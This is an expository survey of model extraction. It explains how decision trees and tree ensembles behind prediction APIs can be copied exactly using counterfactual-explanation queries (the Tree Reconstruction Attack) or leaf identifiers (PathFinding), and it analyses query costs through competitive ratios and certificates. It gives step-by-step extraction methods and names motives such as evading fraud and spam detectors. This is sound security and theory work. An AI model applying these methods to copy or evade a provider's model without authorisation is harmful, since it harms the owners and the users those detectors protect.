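# Reconstructing machine-learning models by queries: competitive analysis and algorithms with guaranteed fidelity

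## Model extraction, counterfactual explanations and online algorithms

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to chosen inputs, without seeing its code, parameters or training data. The original is called the target model and the copy is called the surrogate. For some kinds of model, a finite number of well-chosen queries provably yields a surrogate that agrees with the target on every input. Anyone who provides or audits such a model will want to know how many queries an exact copy takes, and how few would be enough for someone who already knew the model and only had to confirm it.

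### Prediction interfaces and the reasons for copying

A prediction interface is a web service that accepts an input and returns a model's output. The input is a list of values, one for each feature. For a loan applicant, the features might be income, debt and years in employment. The output is a class label such as "approve" or "refuse", often with a confidence value, the probability that the model assigns to the label. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reviewed five such services. Some, including Amazon and Google, offered predictions but no way to download the model. Google also let model owners charge other people for predictions, at a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

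Owners keep a model behind an interface partly because it was expensive to make. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) cited a model that cost $61,000 per training run, and added that the search for a good design often costs more than the training. Other models carry traces of sensitive records, such as health data. Spam and fraud detectors have to stay secret because a sender who knows their rules can write messages that pass.

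At Google's minimum price in 2016, a copy that needed 10,000 queries would have cost $5, and every later prediction would have been free. The theory counts queries because they determine the price of the copy. Jagielski and colleagues call copying to avoid fees theft, and distinguish it from reconnaissance, in which the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack. With a copy on their own computer, attackers can look for inputs that the target will misclassify, or test whether a particular person's record was in the training data, without sending the owner a stream of suspicious requests.

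### Three grades of copy

How good the surrogate has to be depends on the motive, and Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three grades. A surrogate has *task accuracy* if it is correct about as often as the target, even if the two disagree on particular cases. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs, from a stated distribution, on which surrogate and target give the same label. *Functional equivalence* means agreement on every possible input, including inputs that no real applicant would present.

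A surrogate cannot have both perfect accuracy and perfect fidelity if the target makes mistakes. Suppose the target labels 90 of 100 test cases correctly. A surrogate that got all 100 right would have a fidelity of 90%, because it would differ from the target on the ten mistakes. A surrogate with a fidelity of 100% would repeat all ten. A thief who wants a working product would prefer the accurate surrogate, while someone who plans to get a fraudulent claim past the target needs one that reproduces its mistakes.

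Measured fidelity depends on the sample used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues used ordinary test data and about 10,000 points drawn uniformly at random from the whole input space. Even a uniform sample can miss a disagreement. If surrogate and target differ only in a region that fills 1/100,000 of the space, a sample of 10,000 points has about a 90% chance of containing none from that region, which gives a measured fidelity of 100%. A high score on a sample of any size therefore does not establish functional equivalence, which requires a proof.

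A functionally equivalent surrogate computes the same function as the model but may have different parameters. Recovering the exact parameters is a stricter goal, and for many models no set of queries is enough to do so. In the common type of neural network built from rectified linear units (which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero), doubling the weights and bias that feed a unit and halving the weights that leave it changes no output.

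Some models cannot be copied exactly with a reasonable number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct small neural networks whose output is nonzero only in a tiny part of the input space, so a copier may have to search almost the whole space to find that part. An efficient exact method must therefore assume something about the target's structure. Models built from decision trees have a structure well suited to exact copying.

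### Decision trees, random forests and boosted trees

A decision tree is a branching series of questions, each about a single feature, such as whether income is at least 40 or debt is at most 10. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the predicted label. Each answer also sets a lower or upper limit on one feature, so the inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box, a region with a lower and an upper limit on each feature. With two features, the box is a rectangle.

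A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data and limited to a random selection of features at each split. The forest outputs the label that most of its trees predict. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors that remain when the earlier trees are combined. A boosted model adds up the numbers at the leaves that an input reaches, and the total determines the label.

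Forests and boosted models divide the input space into boxes, just as a single tree does. Extending every threshold of every tree across the whole space produces a grid. Each tree's output is constant within a cell, so the forest's vote or the boosted model's total is constant there too.

Take a forest of three very small trees that decides on loans, with amounts in thousands of dollars. The first tree approves incomes of at least 30, the second approves incomes of at least 40, and the third approves debts of at most 10. The majority decides:

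| Income | Debt at most 10 | Debt above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| below 30 | refuse | refuse |
| 30 to below 40 | approve | refuse |
| 40 or more | approve | approve |

A single tree can compute the same function. Its first split approves incomes of at least 40, its second refuses incomes below 30, and it tests debt only for the incomes in between. Any forest or boosted tree model has an equivalent single tree, so *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) treats trees and their ensembles as one class, the models whose decision boundaries run parallel to the axes. The single tree may be much bigger than the ensemble. Ten features with nine thresholds each give a grid of ten billion cells, although many neighbouring cells will usually share a label and merge into larger boxes.

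A copier therefore has to find the position of the boundaries and the label of each box. A split level is a threshold on one feature at which the prediction can change. The small forest has three split levels, two on income and one on debt.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation for an input is a nearby input that receives a different prediction. Suppose someone with an income of 35 and a debt of 14 applies to the lender with the three-tree forest. The first tree approves, the other two do not, and the lender refuses the loan. With a counterfactual explanation, the applicant would also learn that the lender would have approved the loan if the debt had been 10 and the income the same.

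An income of 40 with the debt unchanged would also have been enough. Which of the two inputs is nearer depends on the measure of distance. In dollars, the debt has to change by 4 and the income by 5, so the input with the lower debt is the nearest counterfactual. As a fraction of the present value, the debt has to fall by 29% and the income has to rise by only 14%, so the input with the higher income is nearer. Any guarantee about counterfactuals therefore has to state its measure of distance.

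Such answers give a copier much more information than labels do. The refusal alone reveals the label of one point. The explanation also reveals that an applicant with this income and a debt of 10 gets the loan. If the service always returns the nearest counterfactual in dollars, the copier can also infer that the service refuses every applicant less than 4 away from this one, so the boundary passes exactly through the point returned. The formal theory makes this assumption and replaces the real service with an oracle, an idealised service with exactly stated rules.

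Providers still have reasons to offer explanations. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list counterfactuals and scores for each feature's influence among the common forms of explanation, and say explanations are particularly important where people cannot read the model directly. They also warn that explanations can mislead. According to Ezzeddine (2025), commercial prediction platforms, such as services from Amazon and Google, have started to return explanations with their decisions. Khouna and colleagues also cite legal pressure, in particular the transparency requirements in Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act.

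### Online algorithms and the competitive ratio

A copier chooses each query knowing only the answers so far. This makes its procedure an online algorithm, which must act on the input it has received without knowing what comes next. "Online" here does not refer to the internet. An offline algorithm has the whole input from the start. Competitive analysis compares the performance of the two.

The standard example is ski rental. In MIT's course notes *Competitive Analysis* (2006), renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 10. The skier does not know how many days of skiing lie ahead, because boredom or a broken leg may end the season at any time. A skier who knew the number would rent for a season shorter than ten days, buy at once for a longer one, and do either for exactly ten. The offline cost is therefore the number of days or 10, whichever is smaller.

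A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can only fix a day on which to stop renting and buy skis. An imaginary adversary who knows this rule then picks the season length for which it performs worst. That season always ends on the day of the purchase, just after the skier has paid for skis that won't be used again.

| Skier buys on day | Season ends on day | Skier pays | Offline cost | Ratio |
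|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

A rule's competitive ratio is the largest value that the last column can take over all possible seasons. Buying on day 10 has the smallest ratio, 1.9, of all rules that fix the day in advance. In general, if skis cost *s* times the daily rent, the best such rule is to buy on day *s*, with a ratio of 2 − 1/*s*. The MIT notes lower the expected ratio to about 1.70 by tossing a biased coin to choose between buying on day 5 and on day 10, provided that the adversary cannot see the result.

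A ratio of this kind describes the worst case, and most cases are milder. For example, a skier who follows the day-10 rule but gives up after three days pays 3, which is the offline cost. The ratio also doesn't measure absolute cost. It is 10 in the first row of the table only because the offline cost there is 1, while the skier who buys on day 20 spends almost three times as much money but has a much smaller ratio. Calculating a bill or a number of queries from the ratio also requires the offline cost.

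*Amortized Efficiency Of List Update and Paging Rules* (Sleator and Tarjan, 1985) made the comparison influential. It studies a list in which retrieving the item at position *i* takes *i* steps, and a rule that moves each retrieved item to the front. Most earlier work had calculated the average number of steps. Sleator and Tarjan proved that on any sequence of requests the rule takes at most twice as many steps as the best algorithm that knows the whole sequence in advance. For managing computer memory, they found a less favourable factor, which depends on the size of the fast memory, and showed that no online rule can improve on it. Khouna and colleagues credit competitive analysis to Karlin and colleagues (1986), who applied it to processors that share a memory and must decide which blocks of data to keep in their own caches. This decision resembles the skier's choice between a small repeated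 cost and a single large one.

### Exploring an unknown map

Competitive analysis also applies to a robot that has to map an unfamiliar room. In *How to learn an unknown environment. I*, Papadimitriou, Kameda and Deng (1998) divided the distance the robot walks in the worst case by the shortest distance needed to verify the map if the robot had it from the start. To verify the map, the robot must walk far enough to see that every wall is where the map shows it.

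For an unknown room without obstacles (a simple polygon), Hoffmann and colleagues gave a strategy in *The polygon exploration problem* (2001) whose tour is always less than 26.5 times as long as the shortest tour from which the whole room is visible. For rooms with obstacles, *Polygon Exploration with Time Discrete Vision* (2010) reports a proof by Albers and colleagues that no strategy can guarantee a tour within a constant factor of the shortest.

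One can also prove that every strategy sometimes takes a longer tour than a robot with a map would need. *Lower Bounds for the Polygon Exploration Problem*, by Hagius, Icking and Langetepe, describes a triangular room in which the robot starts at the right angle, between two walls of length 1. Each of the other two corners has a tiny recess. The robot must go all the way into one of them, but it cannot tell which until it reaches the line between the corners. The adversary then picks the corner farther from the robot. The robot's best plan is to head for the middle of the line, which gives a tour of length 1 + √2, about 2.41. With a map, it would walk straight to the correct corner and back, a distance of 2. The ratio is about 1.21, and no strategy can guarantee a lower one in this room. With a more elaborate room, the same researchers raised the lower bound to 1.2825 in 2004.

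The analysis of model extraction starts by comparing it to a robot exploring a room. The input space is the room, the decision boundaries are the walls, and each query is a look around. In slides for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Khouna and colleagues present the problem as a riddle about a hidden coloured map. The player may name any point and any rectangle, and learns the nearest point of a different colour inside the rectangle, if there is one. The riddle is whether such answers can reveal the whole map. The comparison with the robot is imperfect, because a robot's sensors take in a whole stretch of wall at once, while a counterfactual gives only the nearest point of the boundary. The robot is also judged by how far it travels, whereas each query counts the same wherever the copier places it.

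Khouna and colleagues designed the Tree Reconstruction Attack (TRA), an algorithm that uses counterfactual explanations to divide the input space into boxes until it has a functionally equivalent copy of a decision tree or tree ensemble. They compared the number of queries it makes with the offline optimum, the fewest queries that someone who already knew the model would need to confirm it. They proved that no other algorithm that divides the space in this way has a better competitive ratio.

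## Stating the reconstruction problem and its best possible cost

The number of queries used to copy a model means little unless one knows which queries the copier could make and how many were unavoidable. Khouna and colleagues formally define both, along with the class of models to which the target must belong.

### The models and the goal

An input consists of *m* feature values, and the input space *X* contains every possible combination of them. Some features are numbers, such as income, and others are categories, such as type of employment. A model *f* is a function that gives each input in *X* a label from a finite list. The class *F* contains every such function whose boundaries run parallel to the axes. These are exactly the functions that decision trees can compute. The copier knows that the target belongs to *F* but need not know how many split levels the target has.

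The copier seeks a surrogate *g* in *F* with *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*. This condition, called functional equivalence, requires only matching outputs, so a single tree can be an exact copy of a forest.

The guarantee depends on the target being in *F*. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is at least four times their debt. The boundary is a slanted line, which no finite number of boxes can reproduce, so a procedure that keeps dividing the space into boxes would never finish. Even for targets in *F*, labels alone cannot prove equivalence if a feature is continuous. After any finite number of labels, the target could still have a thin box that contains none of the points the copier has tried.

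### The counterfactual oracle

The copier therefore needs an oracle that can search a region. The copier chooses an input *x* and a region *E*, and the oracle looks in *E* for an input *x′* with a different label. In the first version of the paper, the oracle had to return the nearest one:

*O*(*f*, *x*, *E*) ∈ argmin *d*(*x*, *x′*), over all *x′* in *E* with *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *d* is the distance measure, and "argmin" is the set of inputs that minimize the distance. If several are equally near, the oracle may return any of them. If *E* contains no input with a different label, the oracle reports that none exists.

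An ordinary customer might also want to limit the search. Someone who cannot pay off any debt could ask for a counterfactual in which the debt stays the same. For the applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 14, whom the three-tree forest refuses, the answer depends on the region as follows (amounts in thousands of dollars, with distance in dollars):

| Region *E* | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
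| all inputs | income 35, debt 10 |
| debt above 10 | income 40, debt 14 |
| income from 30 to below 40, debt above 10 | none |

Since July 2025, the paper has required only a locally optimal counterfactual, which need not be the nearest in the whole region. If the region contains all inputs, the oracle could answer with an income of 40 and a debt of 14, although the input with the lower debt is nearer. The copier can therefore no longer infer that every nearer input in *E* has the same label as *x*. The Tree Reconstruction Attack (TRA) needs only the position of a boundary and doesn't use that inference, so its guarantee still holds and now covers more services.

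Khouna and colleagues describe a locally optimal counterfactual as one on the decision boundary or infinitesimally close to it. Taken literally, this includes an income of 38 with a debt of 10, which is on the boundary even though the change in income is unnecessary, because the lender would approve an income of 35 with the same debt. A copier who inferred a split level from every changed feature would record one at an income of 38, where the target has none. The surrogate could still be correct, but the extra split would require more queries. A true local minimum of the distance excludes such points, because moving the income back towards 35 would shorten the distance without changing the label.

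The words "infinitesimally close" are needed because there may be no nearest refused input. The forest approves an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 14, but it would refuse the same debt with any income below 40. An income of 39.9 is nearer than 39, and 39.99 is nearer still. An exact oracle therefore needs a smallest unit, such as a cent, or a rule for reporting which side of the threshold 40 itself falls on. Otherwise the surrogate could be wrong exactly on the boundary, where functional equivalence also requires it to match the forest.

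### Why "none" is the most informative answer

If the label of *x* is "refuse" and *E* contains no counterfactual, the target labels every input in *E* "refuse". The answer "none" therefore determines the labels of a whole region, usually with infinitely many inputs. A returned counterfactual shows only that a boundary crosses *E*, so the copier must make more queries there. The copy is complete when regions with the answer "none" cover the whole input space.

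The answer "none" has to be true, and a failed search for a counterfactual does not justify it. A false "none" is harder to notice than a badly placed counterfactual, because the copier assigns a single label to the region and never returns to it.

This oracle closely resembles one from learning theory. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studied a learner that tries to identify an unknown set. In a subset query, the learner names a set and asks whether it lies inside the unknown one. The oracle replies "yes", or "no" with an element of the named set that lies outside the unknown one. Asking whether all of *E* has the label of *x* is a question of the same form. Angluin required a learning method to work whichever element the oracle returns, and TRA must likewise work whichever locally optimal counterfactual its oracle returns.

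### What one query includes

In Khouna and colleagues' slides, a query is the pair (*x*, *E*), and the reply contains both the label of *x* and a counterfactual, if one exists. The algorithm obtains the label and the counterfactual on separate lines, but in the proofs they count as one query. For a target with one feature and one threshold, the proof allows three queries: one to find the threshold and two to confirm the label on either side.

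A provider that logs predictions and explanations separately would record six calls for the same copy. The competitive ratio would not change, because the offline query count doubles too, but anyone comparing a published query count with a usage log or price list needs to know which convention applies. With three or more labels, the formal oracle returns a point whose label differs from that of *x*, but not the label itself. The copier has to make another query to learn the label, unless the service includes it in the reply.

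### Certificates and the offline optimum

Let *Q*(*A*, *f*) be the number of queries that algorithm *A* makes to copy the target *f*, and let *Q*(opt, *f*) be the smallest number with which someone who already knows *f* could do it. Khouna and colleagues call *A* *c*-competitive if, for every *f* in *F*,

*Q*(*A*, *f*) ≤ *c* · *Q*(opt, *f*)

The smallest such *c* is the competitive ratio of *A*. *F* contains trees of every size, and a single *c* may not work for all of them, so Khouna and colleagues give the ratio as a function of the number of features and split levels.

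Someone who already knows the target could write down the copy without any queries, so the offline cost must measure the queries needed to prove which model is behind the interface. An auditor might face this task when a bank hands over a file and says it contains the model now in use.

A *certificate* for *f* is a set of queries and answers that fits *f* and no other function in *F*. The offline optimum is the size of the smallest certificate. For the three-tree forest, four queries are enough:

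| Applicant *x* | Region *E* | Label | Counterfactual in *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| income 50, debt 20 | income 40 or more | approve | none |
| income 35, debt 5 | income from 30 to below 40, debt at most 10 | approve | none |
| income 35, debt 20 | income from 30 to below 40, debt above 10 | refuse | none |
| income 20, debt 5 | income below 30 | refuse | none |

The four regions cover the whole input space, so no other function fits.

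Three queries are not enough. An applicant with an income of 28 and a debt of 2 is refused, as is one with 38 and 12, but the applicant halfway between them, with 33 and 7, gets the loan. Applicants with 32 and 8 and with 42 and 18 are approved, but the one halfway between them, with 37 and 13, is refused. A single answer can prove that a box has one label throughout or, if the oracle returns the nearest counterfactual, that the part of the box closer to the query than this counterfactual does. Any such region containing both applicants from one of these pairs would also contain the applicant halfway between them, who has the opposite label. Each answer can therefore establish the label around only one of the four applicants. For trees with *n* split levels, Khouna and colleagues give the optimum as 2*n* + 1 in the paper and *n* + 1 in the slides. The forest has three split levels, so *n*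 + 1 gives the four queries found here.

No correct algorithm can use fewer queries than the offline optimum. If an algorithm stops while two different functions still fit all the answers, it would return the same surrogate for either target, because it would have received the same answers. That surrogate must be wrong for at least one of them. The queries and answers of a correct algorithm therefore form a certificate by the time it stops, so the competitive ratio is at least 1.

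### Teaching sets

Learning theorists defined the same quantity for labels decades earlier. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, considered a teacher who knows a function and gives a learner labelled examples that rule out every other function in the class. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023) calls such a collection a *teaching set*. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the hardest function to teach. Goldman and Kearns also observed that a learner who may ask only for labels needs at least this many labels in the worst case.

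One of Goldman and Kearns's examples is a single box on a grid with *d* dimensions. The teacher shows two opposite corners of the box as positive examples, then a negative example just outside each of the 2*d* faces. The corners keep the learner from choosing a box that is too small, and the negative examples rule out one that is too large. This takes 2 + 2*d* examples (six in two dimensions) regardless of the size of the grid, and Goldman and Kearns proved that in general no smaller number is enough.

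A learner without a teacher may need far more labels. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, the box might be a single cell. An adversary can answer "outside" to each of the first 398 questions, and at least two single cells will still be possible. The learner therefore needs 399 labels, while a teacher could confirm any one cell with at most five, for the cell itself and its four neighbours. The ratio is about 80 or more, entirely because the learner doesn't know where the box is.

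The size of a certificate also depends on the other functions in the class. Goldman and Kearns described a class with one function that labels every input positive and, for each input, another function that labels only that input negative. With 1,000 possible applicants, confirming that a lender approves everyone would take 1,000 labels. If the class lacked the all-positive function, one negative example would be enough to identify any function in it. A claim of provable reconstruction must therefore specify the class. It must also specify the oracle, because a region query with all applicants in *E* would confirm universal approval in one step.

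When the learner can't choose a region, how much a counterfactual helps depends on the problem. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) compares learning from labels alone with learning from an oracle that adds a counterfactual to each label. If exactly one of *n* inputs is positive, finding it may take *n* − 1 label queries, but one counterfactual reveals it. Under one of the distance measures studied, however, the counterfactual oracle never saves more than two queries compared with labels plus a supply of positive and negative examples.

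Finding the smallest certificate is computationally hard. Goldman and Kearns showed that, for labels, it is equivalent to the set cover problem. Each query excludes some rival functions, and the task is to exclude all of them with as few queries as possible. This problem is NP-hard in general, but a greedy method that always picks the query excluding the most remaining rivals comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. A proof of *c*-competitiveness can use a lower bound on the minimum instead of its exact value. If the claimed bound is higher than the true minimum, the stated ratio is too low.

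### Network discovery and verification

Khouna and colleagues took their comparison from robots that explore rooms, but research on mapping the internet offers a closer precedent. In *Network Discovery and Verification* (2005), Beerliova, Eberhard and colleagues assumed that the computers in a network are known but the links between them are not. A query at one computer reveals, for every pair of computers at different distances from it, whether a link joins them. The discovery problem is to map the network with such queries, and the verification problem is to confirm a map already given, using as few queries as possible. Khouna and colleagues later applied the ratio of these two numbers of queries to models. Beerliova and colleagues gave a randomised discovery algorithm whose ratio grows no faster than √(*n* log *n*) for *n* computers, and proved that no deterministic algorithm can have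 a ratio below 3.

Erlebach, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *Network Discovery and Verification with Distance Queries*, studied a weaker query that returns only the distances from one computer to all the others. In their definition, a set of queries discovers a network, and so serves as a certificate for it, if every other network would have given a different answer to at least one of them. They also explained that an algorithm that has found every link can't stop until it has proved that the remaining pairs have no link. For a copier, the answer "none" supplies this kind of proof.

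Five computers in a row show the difference between the two tasks. Someone with the map queries a computer at the end of the row. The distances to the others are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which only a row can produce, so one query verifies the map. Someone without the map has to choose a computer without knowing its position, and an adversary can place that computer in the middle. That query gives two computers at distance 1 and two at distance 2, but not which of them are linked, so a second query is needed. Erlebach and colleagues proved that, with distance queries, the ratio of every deterministic algorithm grows at least as fast as √*n*.

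Reconstruction can also be measured by a plain count of queries. *Tight distance query reconstruction for trees and graphs without long induced cycles* (Bastide and Groenland, 2023) uses the worst-case count, where each query returns the distance between one pair of points. A network of 100 points in which every pair has a link takes 4,950 queries, one for each pair, because any pair left out might be the only one without a link. This is the worst possible count, but the competitive ratio is 1, because someone who already had the map would have to check the same 4,950 pairs. A provider needs the plain count to set a query limit, while the ratio separates the difficulty of the target from the copier's ignorance of it.

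### Why the region must be a box

The paper allows *E* to be any subset of the input space, but in the slides, Khouna and colleagues use rectangles. The following argument shows that the competitive ratio is informative only with rectangles or, for more features, boxes.

If *E* may be any subset, someone who knows the target can certify it with one query per label, however complicated the target is. With two labels, the first query uses a refused applicant as *x* and all the inputs that the target refuses as *E*. The answer is "refuse", with no counterfactual. The second query does the same for the approved inputs. Together the two regions cover the space, so the certificate is complete.

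If the target is a chessboard, with two features and 64 squares of alternating labels, and *E* must be a box, a certificate needs 64 queries because no box with a single label can extend beyond one square. If *E* may be any subset, two queries are enough, one for the black squares and one for the white. A copier who uses each counterfactual to cut one box into two needs 63 queries to separate the squares and 64 more to confirm them, 127 in all. This is about twice as many queries as the box certificate needs, and 63.5 times as many as the certificate with arbitrary regions needs.

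With arbitrary regions, the offline cost would no longer depend on the complexity of the target. For two labels, the ratio would be half the copier's query count. The verifier would need so few queries because each query could contain the answer. For example, describing all the black squares to the oracle requires describing the whole model. A box is only a list of lower and upper limits, so a verifier has to confirm a complicated model piece by piece.

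Copiers would also benefit. Angluin found a similar effect with equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a set and receives either confirmation or a counterexample. If the learner must propose one of the *N* candidate sets, it may need *N* − 1 queries. If it may propose any set, it can choose the majority vote of the remaining candidates, and each counterexample then eliminates at least half of them. For 1,024 candidates, the worst case falls from 1,023 queries to 10.

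If a copier could query arbitrary regions, it could test each of these proposals with at most two queries to the counterfactual oracle. The first region would contain all the inputs that most of the remaining models approve, and the second would contain all the other inputs. A wrong label or a counterfactual in either region would eliminate at least half of the remaining models, so 20 queries would be enough to find the right one among 1,024.

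Restricting *E* to boxes does not limit TRA, because TRA starts with the whole input space and cuts it only at thresholds, so every region it submits is already a box. The paper's proofs also fit this restriction, since they count the confirmation of each leaf separately, even for the all-knowing verifier.

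## Reconstructing a tree from labels or leaf identifiers

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues showed that a decision tree can be copied exactly without counterfactuals if the service's answer to each query identifies the leaf that the input reached. If the service returns only labels, an exact copy is possible for some trees with yes/no features, but not for trees with continuous ones.

### What a leaf identifier reveals

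BigML, one of the services that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, returned a confidence value with each label. It calculated the value from the training records in the leaf, so two leaves with the same label often had different confidences. The label and confidence together can therefore serve as a leaf identifier.

An identifier is worth more than a label because the inputs that reach a leaf fill a box. If two inputs reach the same leaf, so does every input between them. Take the single tree that computes the same function as the three-tree forest. It has four leaves (amounts in thousands of dollars):

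| Leaf | Income | Debt | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 or more | any | approve |
| B | below 30 | any | refuse |
| C | 30 to below 40 | at most 10 | approve |
| D | 30 to below 40 | above 10 | refuse |

If applicants with the same debt and incomes of 50 and 90 both reach leaf A, the lender approves everyone with that debt and an income in between. If the two answers were only "approve", without identifiers, the lender could still refuse someone in between. With identifiers, two queries at opposite corners of a box can determine the decision for the whole box, much as the answer "none" does for a copier with counterfactuals.

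### The PathFinding algorithm

The algorithm, which Khouna and colleagues call PathFinding, starts from a random input and finds the limits of its leaf by varying one feature at a time. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50, and the first applicant, for whom the model returns leaf D, has an income of 35 and a debt of 14.

The copier keeps the debt at 14 and tries both ends of the income range. An income of 0 leads to leaf B and an income of 100 to leaf A, so a threshold must lie between them. An income of 50 also leads to A, so the range from 50 to 100 needs no further search. The copier tries 25 (leaf B), then 37.5 (leaf D), and keeps halving the intervals whose ends lie in different leaves until it has located the thresholds at 30 and 40. It then returns the income to 35, varies the debt, and finds the threshold at 10. For a categorical feature, it tries every category.

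The search has now found all the limits of leaf D, as well as inputs in the other three leaves. The copier puts these inputs in a queue and takes them out one by one, skipping any whose leaf it has already explored and repeating the procedure for the rest. When the queue is empty, the list of leaves, with their limits and labels, is the copy.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that this procedure finds every leaf, provided that each leaf has its own identifier and no interval between thresholds is narrower than the precision of the search. Suppose the procedure missed a leaf. Among the leaves it explored, take one whose path shares the most nodes with the path to the missing leaf. The two paths split at a node that tests some feature. When the copier varied that feature, it must have found an input on the other side of the split, and it later explored that input's leaf. But the path to that leaf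 shares even more nodes with the path to the missing leaf, which contradicts the choice.

### The cost of finding a threshold by halving

Each query halves the interval that contains the threshold, so reaching a precision of *ε* on a range of length *b* takes about log₂(*b*/*ε*) queries. For a range of length 1 and a precision of 0.00001, log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6, so the search takes 17 queries. Each further decimal place takes three or four more queries.

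A counterfactual gives the position of a threshold in one answer, because the reply contains the threshold as a number.

PathFinding may repeat the search for every leaf and every feature. For a tree with *m* leaves and *d* numeric features, the bound on the number of queries is proportional to *m*² · *d* · log₂(*b*/*ε*). For 26 leaves, 11 numeric features and ten queries per threshold, this product is about 74,000. The bound is very loose because it allows each feature to have as many thresholds as the tree has leaves. Tramèr and colleagues used 1,722 queries for a tree with nearly the same description.

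The copy is exact if the values of each feature are multiples of *ε*, as with amounts in whole cents. If a feature can take any value, the copy may be wrong in a thin strip beside each threshold. Khouna and colleagues therefore describe PathFinding's result as approximate functional equivalence. In their experiments, PathFinding ran with a precision of 0.00001 and needed far more queries than TRA.

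### Leaving features blank

Some services accept inputs with missing values. At BigML, the tree stopped at the first node that tested a missing feature and returned that node's prediction and confidence. This lets a copier reconstruct the tree from the root down.

A completely blank application stops at the root. In the loan tree, filling in only the debt changes nothing, because the root tests income. Filling in the income moves the application past the root, so the copier knows which feature to search. BigML's replies also listed the features on the path, including the one tested where the application stopped.

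Allowing blanks in the inputs saves searches because the algorithm looks only for thresholds that matter at that point in the tree. With complete inputs, PathFinding locates the income thresholds again for each of the four leaves and the debt threshold for two of them, for a total of ten searches. With blanks, three searches are enough.

### The original experiments

Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions on eight trees that BigML users had made public, with a precision of 0.001. The fidelity figures are for test data.

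| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Complete inputs: queries (fidelity) | With blanks: queries (fidelity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 (100%) | 29,609 (100%) |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 (92.45%) | 4,013 (100%) |
| GSS survey | 159 | 113 | 7,434 (99.98%) | 2,752 (100%) |
| Email importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 (99.13%) | 4,081 (99.81%) |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 (87.20%) | 21,808 (99.70%) |
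| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 (100%) | 1,150 (100%) |
| Medical cover | 49 | 49 | 5,966 (100%) | 1,788 (100%) |
| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 (100%) | 7,390 (100%) |

The copies were perfect for all three trees with a different identifier for each leaf. When leaves share an identifier, the copier can treat two of them as one and miss the threshold between them. The steak tree had only 28 identifiers for 193 leaves, and the search with complete inputs used few queries because it never reached most of the tree. The spam copy agreed with its target on 100.00% of a uniform sample of inputs but on only 87.20% of the test emails, so testing on a uniform sample alone would have missed the failure.

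For the German credit tree, Tramèr and colleagues also ran the attack online from a second BigML account. The version with blanks took 631 seconds, most of it spent waiting for replies.

Whether the method works on a current service depends on what the service returns. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) listed the leaf among the information that Google and Microsoft provided for decision trees. *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) still names BigML as a platform that accepts blanks. It also finds that earlier attacks often perform poorly or fail on services without such rich output. Its own attack gets the missing information from the processor running the tree, which requires control of the operating system or the software that manages virtual machines.

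### Why PathFinding fails on forests

An input to a random forest reaches one leaf in every tree, but the service returns only the combined vote. In the three-tree forest, an applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 5 gets two of the three votes for approval, and an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 14 gets two from a different pair of trees. If the service reports the share of votes as its confidence, both answers are "approve, 67%", and PathFinding would treat them as one leaf. But an applicant halfway between them, with an income of 40 and a debt of 9.5, gets all three votes. The inputs with the same answer no longer fill a box, so the copier can't infer the answers for inputs that lie between two matching ones.

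Tramèr and colleagues did not test forests, but suspected that they would be harder to copy. The difficulty would disappear if the service reported which leaf an input reached in every tree. Inputs that share all of these leaves fill a box, so PathFinding could use the list of leaves as an identifier, although it might have to visit a huge number of boxes.

### Learning a tree from labels alone

A copier who receives only labels faces a problem that learning theorists studied long before prediction services existed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues made this connection explicit by defining an attack on a class of models as having error *ε* and confidence 1 − *δ* if, for every target in the class, it has probability at least 1 − *δ* of producing a copy with error at most *ε*. Any algorithm that learns the class from labels of inputs it chooses is such an attack, with the same number of queries.

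In a Boolean decision tree, the features and labels have only two values each. An algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour learns such a tree with *m* nodes and *n* features from a number of labels that is polynomial in *n*, *m*, 1/*ε* and log(1/*δ*), so it grows no faster than some fixed power of these quantities. Here *ε* is the allowed error, measured as the share of all possible inputs on which copy and target disagree, and *δ* is the allowed probability of exceeding it. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so an error of 1% allows up to 10,485 wrong answers. With *δ* = 0.05, the copy may exceed that error in one run out of 20.

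The algorithm relies on parities. The parity of a group of features is whether an odd number of them are "yes". Every Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities, and for a small tree, a few groups have most of the weight. The algorithm repeatedly splits the collection of all groups in half, estimates the weight of each part from labels, and discards the parts with almost no weight. The resulting copy may not be a tree. The method described in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) produces an actual tree but takes more computation. Its running time grows slightly faster than any fixed power of *n*, even for a constant error.

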